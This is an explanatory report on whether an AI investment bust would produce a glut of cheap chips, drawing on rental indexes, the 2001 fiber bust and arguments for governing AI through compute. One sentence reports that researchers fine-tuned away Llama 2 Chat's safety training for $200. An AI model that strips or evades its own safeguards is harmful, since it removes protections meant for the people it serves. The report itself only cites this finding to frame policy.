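# What a Glut of Cheap AI Chips After an Investment Bust Would Do to the Spread of AI Capabilities

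## Why might a bust make AI easier to build and use?

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized computer chips, and a single large data center may hold tens of thousands of them. In late 2025 the biggest technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on chips and data centers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. If customers never pay enough to justify that spending, investment may collapse, but the chips would remain. Their owners might then sell or rent them for a fraction of what they cost, as the owners of optical fiber did after the telecommunications bust of 2001. A compute glut is a period when the supply of chips exceeds demand by so much that rents fall well below the level needed to recover the chips' purchase price.

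Cheap chips could give many more people access to advanced AI and weaken laws that governments wrote while chips were scarce. As of December 2026, these effects still depend on whether a glut develops. The cost of renting chips rose during the year, and signs of a surplus appeared only in its last weeks.

### The chips and what people do with them

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for drawing images. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are examples. "Compute" means the processing capacity that these chips supply. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single basic step of arithmetic. Customers rent compute by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

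Developers first build a general model through pretraining, usually the largest training run, which uses huge amounts of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, usually with far less compute. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) noted that training a leading model took thousands of chips, while running one copy took perhaps a few dozen. They also cited researchers who used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. This was possible because Llama 2 was an open-weight model, meaning that Meta had published its trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware could run or modify it.

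Most AI developers rent their chips. Outside China, they rent mainly from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes them as young and unproven, and lists heavy borrowing among their risks.

Lower chip rents would reduce the cost of training a large model. Sastry and colleagues assumed that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, that a training run achieves 30% of that speed, and that the chip rents for about $5.60 an hour. One GPU-hour then delivers roughly 10^18 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold set by a 2023 US reporting rule, would take about 94 million GPU-hours and cost about $520 million. (They put the cost at "no less than $100 million", but on their assumptions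 that is the price of a run one-fifth as large, about the size of the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4.) If rents fell by four-fifths, the 10^26 run would cost around $105 million. That is still a lot of money, and the developer would still have to find the chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size of one Amazon had recently announced when the paper was written, would need more than six months.

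### The five links of the argument

The case that a bust would spread AI more widely is a chain:

1. Companies build more AI chips than customers will pay to keep busy.
2. The price of buying or renting the chips falls.
3. People and organizations that could not get chips before now own or rent them.
4. They can do something with the chips that they could not do before.
5. Rules that worked because chips were scarce work less well.

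Every link in this chain can fail. Overbuilding may not happen, for example, because demand for compute rises as prices fall and may grow fast enough to absorb even a reckless amount of construction. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that as token prices fell, use surged while spending slowed sharply. Investors care about spending, but chips stay busy if use is high, so the industry could disappoint its shareholders for years without leaving many chips idle.

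Idle chips may not become cheap. Owners may hold on to them in the hope that prices recover, and customers with long contracts may keep paying the old rent. Electricity and buildings also cost money, however cheap the chip was, and an owner would do better to switch a chip off than to rent it out for less than it costs to run. If prices do fall, the buyers may be the same hyperscalers that already own so many chips, and the bust would then make compute cheaper without spreading it.

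Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the Technology Policy Clinic at Princeton University, doubts that newcomers would gain much from the chips. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he thinks three-year-old chips at fire-sale prices would not let them challenge the technology giants, who can afford the latest hardware. Fiber lasted for decades, whereas AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years. This is a strong argument about competition with the leaders, but a weaker one about access. A university laboratory or a criminal group may not be trying to overtake Google, and old chips may be good enough for it to run or adapt a capable open-weight model.

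A more serious doubt seems to be that compute may not be what holds these people back. Building a model also takes data, algorithms and skilled staff, and a glut of chips supplies none of them directly. Using a model has already become cheap without a glut. Phillips attributes the plunge in token prices to cheaper open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who only wants answers can buy them by the token. Cheap chips matter more to people who want to train or alter a model themselves, run one on a large scale, or keep their work private from a provider. Once investors stop pressing for products, some researchers who remain in the field might also use cheap chips to try methods that the boom had crowded out, though nobody can say in advance whether those methods would work.

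A bust could lead governments to tighten the rules on chips even as enforcement weakens. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) raises the possibility that the United States would respond to a bust with new export controls on advanced chips, to limit its rivals' gains. It also calls such controls blunt, and says that black-market trade makes them harder to enforce and that they can push rivals to develop their own technology.

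### Falling shares, scarce credit and surplus chips

A "bust" can mean a crash in share prices, a halt in lending, or a surplus of chips, and any of these can happen without the others. Only a surplus of chips starts the chain described above. In the autumn of 2026, share prices and lending both fell sharply without a chip surplus.

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to 11.9% below its October record. Nvidia fell 9.3% that day and its rival AMD fell 17.3%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and a fall in it adds no chips to the market. Investors sold because voters in the midterm elections had backed limits on data centers, which would instead hold back the supply of compute if they came into force.

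Credit tightened in the same days. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that banks eager to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier had become reluctant, in some cases even where Anthropic or Google backed the loan. Neoclouds and independent data center operators were hit hardest. Shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had fallen 35% since the start of the year. Another, Nebius, dropped a planned bond issue in October but secured a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup the same month, partly to buy GPUs. Lenders had become more selective but were still lending. Goldman Sachs still expected hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in fiscal 2026.

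A credit crunch would have two opposing effects on the chip market. Companies that cannot borrow order fewer chips, which over time makes existing chips scarcer and keeps their rents higher. Companies that cannot refinance may default, and their creditors may sell the chips quickly, possibly at a low price. A forced sale doesn't change the number of chips in the world, so rents stay low only if demand for compute is also weak.

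Phillips reports that GPU rents rose over the year to late November, even during the sell-off in AI shares. The first evidence of a surplus appeared at about the same time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks, and in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say that some AI startups are quietly looking for tenants. This evidence is still well short of a glut, because it covers only a few weeks and follows a year of rising rents.

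### Why governments regulate through compute

The last step in the argument concerns law. It depends on governments' decision, when chips were hard to get, to regulate AI through chips rather than its other ingredients. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall it once it is public, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one user can fully use at a time. Sastry and colleagues, 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make the fullest case for basing regulation on that difference.

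Part of their case is that models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Computation per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying far more chips. A regulator who watches the largest concentrations of chips therefore has a good idea of who can build the most advanced models.

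Governments could instead regulate what people do with finished models, as they do with most products. Sastry and colleagues expected such rules to exist but thought they would not be enough on their own. A copy of a model needs so few chips to run that it can escape notice, and thieves may steal an unreleased model. Some harms also do not depend on how much a model is used. For example, a single design for a new pathogen could spread as easily as any other file.

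The United States had already acted on this reasoning. In October 2022 it barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organizations. A year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented that much compute from American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws have since used compute thresholds.

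Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which isn't possible with talent. It also comes from a concentrated supply chain. When the paper came out, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

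### What a glut would erode

The same paper warns that these tools become less effective over time. Control through compute works best when a given ability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. Better algorithms, better chips and techniques for splitting a training run between sites were weakening all of these conditions, making AI "somewhat less governable" every year. Sastry and colleagues did not expect control over the most capable models to disappear. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the few developers with the largest clusters will keep building the most capable ones, even as everyone else reaches the level those developers had reached some years earlier.

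They had gradual technical progress in mind. A glut would lower the price of compute without such progress, perhaps within months, and the effect could fade as the old chips failed or demand recovered. The glut would not change how much compute a given ability takes, and it would affect the four properties unevenly.

Cheaper chip rental would change who can afford 10^26 operations, though the operations could be counted just as before. Sastry and colleagues reassured readers that no individual, university laboratory or startup would operate at that level, but this depended on the price. The supply chain would stay just as concentrated, but control over factories only gives control over new chips. A glut would make the stock of chips already sold more important, and second-hand buyers don't need to approach Nvidia or TSMC.

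How easy the chips are to detect depends on whether they move. If another company takes over a bankrupt neocloud's entire data center, the chips stay in the same building, drawing the same power under a new leaseholder. If creditors sell the servers rack by rack, the chips may end up in many small sites that are much harder to find but also much less useful for the largest training runs.

Excludability looks the most vulnerable to a bust. The holder of a chip could still refuse to let anyone else use it, but a rule that relies on refusal needs holders who are willing to refuse. Sastry and colleagues observed that cloud companies have a profit motive to grant too much access even in ordinary times. A company with empty servers and a loan payment due loses badly needed income when it turns away a questionable customer, whereas a company with full data centers loses little. If the chips have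 passed to many owners, that customer also has more places to try.

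## What happened to surplus fiber after 2001, and are chips like fiber?

Optical fiber is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more of it than their customers could use. Publicly traded American carriers raised capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002, according to Doms's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that companies worldwide had laid 100 million miles of fiber in two years and spent $35 billion on the networks.

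Demand kept growing, but capacity grew much faster. Builders and investors believed that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at Bell Labs, found that it doubled about once a year. His estimates in *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* imply that traffic on the main American long-distance lines grew about 16-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, he calculates that potential capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years, because carriers ended up with five times as many miles of fiber and better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data.

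Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, failed even though it correctly forecast that traffic would double every year. According to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), its mistake was to assume that competitors would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Telecom use was growing quickly too, so the growth in AI use, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that a glut is coming, does not rule one out.

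### How far prices fell

Fiber is "dark" until a carrier lights it by attaching the lasers and switches that send data through it. Only 5% of the fiber in the ground was lit in mid-2001. That December, Channel Futures (2001) reported a forecast by the research firm TeleChoice that the dark fiber could run out as early as 2004. But by 2004, carriers had lit only about 11% of the fiber between major American and European cities, according to an estimate in Wired (2004). Each strand can carry many channels of light at once, and most channels in the lit strands were unused. Laser Focus World cites an estimate that carriers had lit a tenth of the channels in a tenth of the fibers, or about 1% of the total capacity.

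Bandwidth prices between major cities fell by about 70% in each of three successive years, according to the research firm TeleGeography (Mark, 2002, *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*). A New York–Los Angeles line that carried 155 megabits a second cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002. TeleGeography thought then that the fall was nearly over because prices were already at or below cost. A year later it again saw prices stabilizing, but they roughly halved in the twelve months to September 2004. Stephan Beckert, its research director, told Wired that carriers kept "finding ways of redefining cost". In early 2006, prices still barely covered the administrative cost of running a network, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006).

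A carrier that sheds its debts in bankruptcy no longer needs to earn back what its network cost, so it can charge less than a solvent competitor. The chairman of Band-X, a telecom service provider, told Wired that this was one reason prices had not settled. But TeleGeography's data from the year before suggest a different cause. In Lightwave's *Bankrupt carriers avoiding price wars, according to TeleGeography research* (2003), Beckert said that the most aggressive pricing came from established carriers and from companies in financial trouble but not yet bankrupt. If neoclouds behaved the same way, chip rents could fall well before any of them defaulted.

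### Who bought the networks

According to *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004), the United States had 19 national fiber networks by 2001, and almost all of their owners were in bankruptcy in 2002. Hogendorn thinks there was less physical overbuilding than the number of networks suggests. More than half of the expansion consisted of long leases and swaps, in which carriers sold one another space in the same trenches. Seven companies owned most of the routes, but many more sold capacity on them, and the competition drove prices down. The AI startups now trying to rent out servers they don't need similarly increase the number of sellers without increasing the number of chips.

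The steepest discount was on a transatlantic cable that the carrier 360networks had built for about $850 million. Columbia Ventures, a private investment firm, bought it out of bankruptcy for $18 million, about 2% of what it cost to build. By Odlyzko's figures, the cable's already lit capacity was nearly three times the average Internet traffic across the Atlantic.

Global Crossing spent $7 billion on its network and owed $12.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002). Hong Kong's Hutchison Whampoa and the government-owned Singapore Technologies Telemedia first offered $750 million for 79% of the company, but creditors refused. The two sides later agreed on $250 million for 61.5%. An adviser to Global Crossing testified that the long auction had drawn only three credible bids,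 according to CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less*. The Defense Department and the FBI then objected, fearing that Hutchison had ties to the Chinese government, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2003). Hutchison withdrew, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia took the whole stake. A dealer cited in GlobalCapital's *Global Trades Up After Hutchison Bows-Out* estimated that Global Crossing's bank lenders could expect to recover about 23 cents on the dollar.

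India's leading telephone company, VSNL, paid $130 million for the conglomerate Tyco's undersea network of more than 60,000 km. The market had valued the network at more than $3 billion at the height of the bubble, according to Network Computing's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price* (2004). Level 3, which had overbuilt, survived and bought its bankrupt rival Genuity for $137 million, according to Haley's *Level 3 Closes Genuity Buy, Inks Verizon Contract* (2003).

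The bust brought in new owners, but few were small. Several were large foreign companies that gained a position in international networks they could hardly have afforded to build. Cogent, founded in 1999, looks more like the upstart of popular accounts, and it bought distressed companies between 2001 and 2004. But its chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, told investors it was a "common misconception" that the company owed its existence to those purchases, according to Fierce Network.

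### What cheap fiber made possible

The 360networks cable shows the effect of a fire sale most clearly. By May 2003 its new operator, Hibernia Atlantic, was working with a partner to offer companies transatlantic links for copying their data. Network Computing's *CNT Goes Cheap-Sea Diving* (2003) reports that the two claimed to charge 80% less than was typical. Hibernia's owners sold the business in 2017 for more than $600 million, according to Locke Lord, their law firm. By then it had two London–New York cables, one of them the fastest on the route, so the low purchase price in 2002 explains only part of the sale price.

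Ordinary Internet users gained less than the fall in wholesale prices might suggest. Beckert believed that Internet providers were passing on some of their savings, but those savings were small. Odlyzko put the cost of long-distance transport at about $2 a month for each household with broadband, at a time when a typical bill was $50, so making it free would have cut the bill by only 4%. The local connection was the expensive part, and it had much less competition. A standard business line that cost $1,000 to $2,000 a month in 2000 still cost $650 to $700 in 2004, while long-distance prices had fallen by more than 90%.

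India shows a similar bottleneck. VSNL expected its purchase to give the country's software and outsourcing companies more bandwidth, according to Rediff's *VSNL completes Tyco acquisition* (2005). Those industries did grow, but the buyer's stated expectation is weak evidence that cheap cable caused the growth. VSNL had a history of keeping capacity scarce. A contributor to a network operators' mailing list, who signed as srs, recalled that the company had controlled the Indian landing point of an earlier cable and agreed to sell at most 10% of the available capacity.

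Much of the surplus fiber sat idle for over a decade, until streaming and other uses absorbed a good part of it in the early 2010s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). This timing gives some support to the view, held by many people, that the surplus made streaming video possible. But it doesn't show that streaming needed the surplus, because carriers might have laid new fiber when the demand came.

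Odlyzko says he lacks hard data, but his impression from talking to people in the industry is that carriers never lit much of the fiber from around 2000 because better fiber came on the market. Carriers had often buried four conduits (protective pipes) and filled only one, and in some cases they later threaded the new fiber through the empty ones. If he is right, some of the boom's most durable value was in the conduits.

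### Chips compared with fiber

The case for expecting AI chips to follow fiber is that owners of both have the same incentives when setting prices. Once they have spent the money on capacity, they are better off renting it out for anything above its running cost than leaving it idle. With enough competing sellers, prices can fall by 90% even while use doubles every year.

Hogendorn divides a network into the part that owners can't move or use for anything else (the route, the conduit and the fiber) and the equipment at the ends, which they can resell or install elsewhere. AI chips belong with the equipment. Odlyzko thought the excess of long-distance fiber after the crash was so large that people should regard the fiber as free, but he saw smaller excesses in optical equipment and routers, where obsolescence also made the problem less severe. This seems to me the best historical evidence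 against a long chip glut, since it comes from the same bust as the fiber glut.

Analysts cited by IEEE ComSoc expect most AI processors to be useful for three to five years. Surplus fiber was still useful when streaming video created demand for it a decade later, but a chip left idle that long will be of little use. People would therefore have to use surplus AI chips quickly, and the period of low prices would end as the chips aged, even if demand never recovered.

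Better lasers let an old strand of fiber carry far more data, which worsened the glut at first but made the strand more useful. A better chip, by contrast, replaces the old one. The nearest equivalent for chips is better software. A more efficient open-weight model lets an old chip do more than it could when it was new, but the model also runs on new chips, so it doesn't narrow the gap between old and new.

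Running costs matter more than the comparison with fiber might suggest. The 360networks cable cost about $10 million a year to operate, more than half of its sale price. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to operate, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). At the same discount as the cable, a $50 billion data center would sell for about $1 billion and cost about that much again to run every year. Even a nearly free data center would therefore suit only a buyer with a lot of money or paying customers.

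Chips are easier to move than buried fiber, and customers can rent them from far away. The fiber glut was partly local. In 2004, access between Paris and Frankfurt, where many networks competed, cost about a tenth as much as access between Frankfurt and Belgrade. By contrast, a surplus of chips in Texas could lower rental prices for a customer in Belgrade without anyone moving a server. The newest equipment is harder to resell physically because a leading-edge rack draws about 120 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary office or laboratory can supply. Older servers with four to eight GPUs are easier to sell one at a time.

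### The parts of a data center that last

A data center also includes a building, a power connection and cooling, which can outlast several generations of chips. *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on automated financial research, reports that Alphabet's capital spending was $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with about 60% going to servers and 40% to data centers and networking. The long-lived share is somewhat below 40%, because networking equipment ages too. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that this mix of long-lived and short-lived assets is risky because investors may finance a data center over many years, assuming its chips will stay busy, and then find that its economic life is shorter than the loan.

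These parts are the closest match to the empty conduits. A new owner could replace the old chips with better ones without waiting the years it can take to get a power connection. That could make a later expansion of AI cheaper. But the benefit would go to companies that can afford new chips, and a university or small developer hoping for cheap old ones would gain little.

The owners also differ. Heavily indebted newcomers built much of the surplus fiber. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that much of today's AI investment comes from profitable companies with large cash flows. A profitable owner can keep its chips for its own use, and no creditor can force it to sell. This protection is incomplete, since Alphabet's cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 and both Alphabet and Amazon took on much more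 debt. The neoclouds look more like the failed carriers.

### Graphics cards after the cryptocurrency crash

A smaller and more recent bust involved GPUs themselves. CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, using GPUs to earn ether, the Ethereum network's currency. It had a few thousand GPUs by the end of 2018, according to The Fab's *Neoclouds and Circular Money*, an online history of the chip industry. The cryptocurrency crash of 2018 and 2019 made mining unprofitable. By 2020, universities and small companies were willing to rent idle GPUs by the hour for machine learning, and CoreWeave earned better margins from these rentals than it ever had from mining.

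The mining cards are good evidence for the early steps of the argument about cheap chips. After prices collapsed in one industry, smaller users in another could rent its hardware within a year or two. But the mining cards could move into a growing field. After an AI bust, the field that valued the chips most would itself be in trouble, and owners would have to find new customers within AI or in other computation-heavy work, such as scientific simulation.

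CoreWeave's later growth depended little on surplus cards. Nvidia invested in the company and gave it early access to new H100s, and in August 2023 CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in debt with H100s as collateral. Crusoe, another neocloud, had mined Bitcoin with electricity from waste gas at oil wells. It used its experience building power supplies and data centers to move into AI, and sold the mining business in March 2025.

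## Is there a glut now, and what could cause one?

At market rates in early December 2026, an AI chip still earned far more than it cost, so there was no glut. But chip rents have previously fallen a long way during an investment boom.

### Chip rents since 2023

The H100 first rented for about $4.70 an hour, and startups racing to train models were soon paying more than $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. At $4.70, an owner could recover the purchase price in less than a year and a half, so investors ordered many more chips. These took a long time to arrive, and rents fell by roughly half between late 2023 and October 2025. The lowest rent on a one-year contract was $1.70 an hour, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent.

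The rent on one-year H100 contracts passed $2 an hour in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March. Most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the B200, B300 and GB300) do the same work more cheaply than the previous Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips, half of the providers it asked had none left. Coding agents, video generators and open-weight models were all using more compute. Supply was also growing more slowly than planned, because a jump in memory prices made servers so expensive that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects. AI laboratories also renewed the leases on their old clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

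A fall in B200 rents in early summer did not last. Ornn, a company that compiles an index from actual rental deals, had the B200 at a record $6.11 on May 30. The rate then slipped, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would reach a new high, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). But by November the B200's spot rent, the price for immediate use without a long contract, was 28% higher than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which draws on another index company, Silicon Data.

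Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page listed hourly rents of $3.10 for the H100 and $6.94 for the B200 on November 21. The company's late-November figures were $3.08 for the H100, up 57% from a year before, and $7.21 for the B200.

### Why the price indexes disagree

In mid-October the average H100 rental price was $2.74 an hour in an index of neocloud transactions, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Reported prices for the B200 were further apart in late November. Silicon Data put it at about $7 an hour, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52.

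This is partly because the companies measure different things. Ornn records completed deals. Silicon Data separates neoclouds from hyperscalers, which tend to charge more. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts, and Platts, an agency better known for oil prices, publishes its own assessments.

Advertised prices are the least informative. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for months, changing them only when their servers are nearly full or too many are idle. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of chips in use a better guide to on-demand business than the price. If demand weakened, more servers would sit idle before providers cut their advertised prices.

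An index can also lag in a crash because of how its makers protect it from bad data. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that rejects implausible jumps and, when a source stops reporting, keeps using its last price for a while. These precautions are sensible in normal trading, but in a fire sale they could make the index fall more slowly than the prices people were paying.

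The length of the contract makes the largest difference. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data center companies earn per megawatt of capacity under different commitments:

| Customer's commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimated by HSBC) | $22–50 million |
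| Three years (IREN) | over $20 million |
| Five years (IREN, Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million |
| *Cost of building, spread over five years* | *$8.6–11.4 million* |

These contracts suggest that owners expect rents to fall. Nscale's five-year contracts average $13.45 million per megawatt a year, or about $67 million over five years. If Nscale could have earned $40 million per megawatt in the first year from short contracts, the five-year contracts would bring in more only if short contracts averaged less than $6.8 million a year over the other four years. That is less than the yearly share of the building cost. This comparison overstates the owners' pessimism, because a guaranteed tenant makes it much easier to borrow and some of the long contracts may date from when rents were lower.

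The last row of the table also gives a rough test for a glut. By SemiAnalysis's figures, one megawatt supports about 480 GB300 chips. If they run around the clock, the building cost comes to between $2.05 and $2.70 per GPU-hour, before interest and running costs. The B200 rents for about $7 an hour, so spot rents for Blackwell chips would have to fall by roughly 60% before new tenants stopped covering that cost. Companies with five-year contracts near the bottom of the range have a much thinner margin, but their income doesn't depend on the spot price until the contracts end or the tenant defaults.

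### Signs of a surplus in late 2026

After the reports of unsold servers and of startups subletting chips they had overcommitted to, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns large AI data centers, cut its asking price for Blackwell chips in small clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic also chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

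This evidence is second-hand, since Parekh was relaying press accounts, and SemiAnalysis had told its clients of the price cuts. It is also less dramatic than it sounds. The new Blackwell price is about what SpaceX's biggest customers were already paying, so the cut removes a surcharge on small customers. The H200 is an older chip that its main renter no longer wants, yet at $5 it would rent for more than the H100 did when it was new. 50,000 chips are about 0.3% of the 16.3 million AI chips JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026.

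SpaceX also has its own reasons to cut prices early. Most of its leases are short, Anthropic and Google can leave on 90 days' notice, and large numbers of Nvidia's next chips are due in 2027. A company in that position would rather sign customers now than compete with newer hardware later.

Ornn's index is better evidence because it covers many sellers. Parekh reports that by late November the B300's price had fallen 24% since mid-October, while the H200's had fallen 16% and the B200's about 9% since early November. The price of the newest chip, the B300, fell most, which suggests new supply or weaker demand more than aging hardware. SemiAnalysis, which had described a shortage for most of the year, told clients it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown".

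There were earlier signs of this in the prices of longer contracts. Between May and November, the B200's spot rent rose 28%, while rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and only 14% on 24-month contracts, according to 钛媒体. Customers were paying more for immediate access to a chip but were less willing to bet that chips would still be scarce in two years.

### What happened when a US rule freed up chips

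On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. Data center owners who lost Chinese tenants would need new ones, so the rule is a small natural experiment in adding supply. The head of one neocloud estimated that about one gigawatt of capacity might return to the market. That is enough for some 480,000 GB300s, but only 2% of the 50 gigawatts of data centers that *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts builders will add next year.

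Rents hardly reacted. Ornn recorded a single dip, in the B300, which fell 5.7% in the week to November 28, while the B200 rose 4.7% and the H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes. A general increase in supply should have pushed all four down. The B300 had already been falling for a month before the rule took effect, though owners who expected it may have cut their prices in advance.

The effect is hard to isolate because SpaceX's price cuts came out in the same week, and lenders and investors had been pulling back all month. Nine days is also very little time for a data center in Malaysia, say, to lose one tenant and find another. The episode is fair evidence that an extra gigawatt doesn't make rents collapse suddenly when the market is tight, but it's a poor guide to what an addition ten times as large would do.

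### Token prices and chip rents

Between late August and late November 2026, the rents that AI companies pay for B200 chips rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. Silicon Data's token index fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to November 21. That index weights each model by use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company changes its prices.

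Phillips takes the gap as a sign that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed their revenue. In August, SemiAnalysis had reached almost the opposite conclusion. It calculated that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year by selling tokens from one gigawatt of GB300s, while renting the chips would cost about $12 billion at $3 per GPU-hour. The business still looked very profitable at $50 billion a year in rent, the highest price for large amounts of compute at short notice.

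If token prices then halved and each chip produced no more tokens than before, the $100 billion would fall to $50 billion. A laboratory paying the highest rent would have nothing left for staff or research, while one with an old five-year contract would still do well. Better software softens the effect by letting each chip produce more tokens. But the $100 billion assumes that customers pay for nearly everything the chips produce, and many pay a fixed monthly subscription instead.

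The gap can therefore last for some time if profit margins started out wide or investors are willing to cover losses, but it can't keep widening forever. Either customers have to spend more or AI companies will stop paying such high rents. The evidence on spending isn't encouraging for chip owners. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work.

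### How a glut could develop

The most familiar cause of a glut is the one that halved H100 rents after 2023. High rents lead companies to order chips, the chips arrive a year or more later, and by then demand has grown less than expected. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Those chips will still arrive if total spending on tokens stalls in 2027.

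Efficiency gains could have the same effect by letting each chip do more. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that the cheapest open-weight model of comparable ability costs about a fifth as much per task as a closed model. If customers switched without doing more work, they would need less compute or pay much less for it, and the laboratories that rent the largest clusters would lose revenue. But Ornn thinks open-weight models support the rents of older chips by giving them useful work. So far in 2026, use seems to have grown faster than efficiency, since chip rents rose while token prices fell.

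Chips could also arrive faster than buildings with the power to run them. The surplus chips would sit in warehouses and might sell cheaply, but nobody could rent them until they had power, so rents for working chips could stay high. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the reverse, with so many new data centers in 2027 that chips run short. They count more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thinks builders will finish only about 25 gigawatts in the whole year, but Ontiveros and colleagues dismiss that figure as a "hunch".

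If each of JPMorgan's 23.3 million chips drew as much power as a GB300, they would need about 49 gigawatts. Many draw less, so the capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts would be enough for all of them. Under Gerstner's forecast, millions of chips might sit unused for lack of capacity. The data center limits that voters backed in November could bring the total closer to his figure.

### How a credit crunch can raise rents

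A credit crunch can keep chip rents up by cutting orders for new chips, and borrowing costs in late 2026 suggest how strong that effect could be. CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt, which is backed by contracts with highly rated customers. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want yields of 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

Suppose a company borrows $50 million to build one megawatt of capacity, the cost Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in October, and repays it in equal installments over five years. It pays about $12.2 million a year at 7% interest and about $14.9 million at 15%. With 480 chips running around the clock, the rent it needs to cover those payments rises from $2.90 to $3.55 per GPU-hour, before running costs. A company that has to borrow at 15% won't build if it doubts it can get $3.55.

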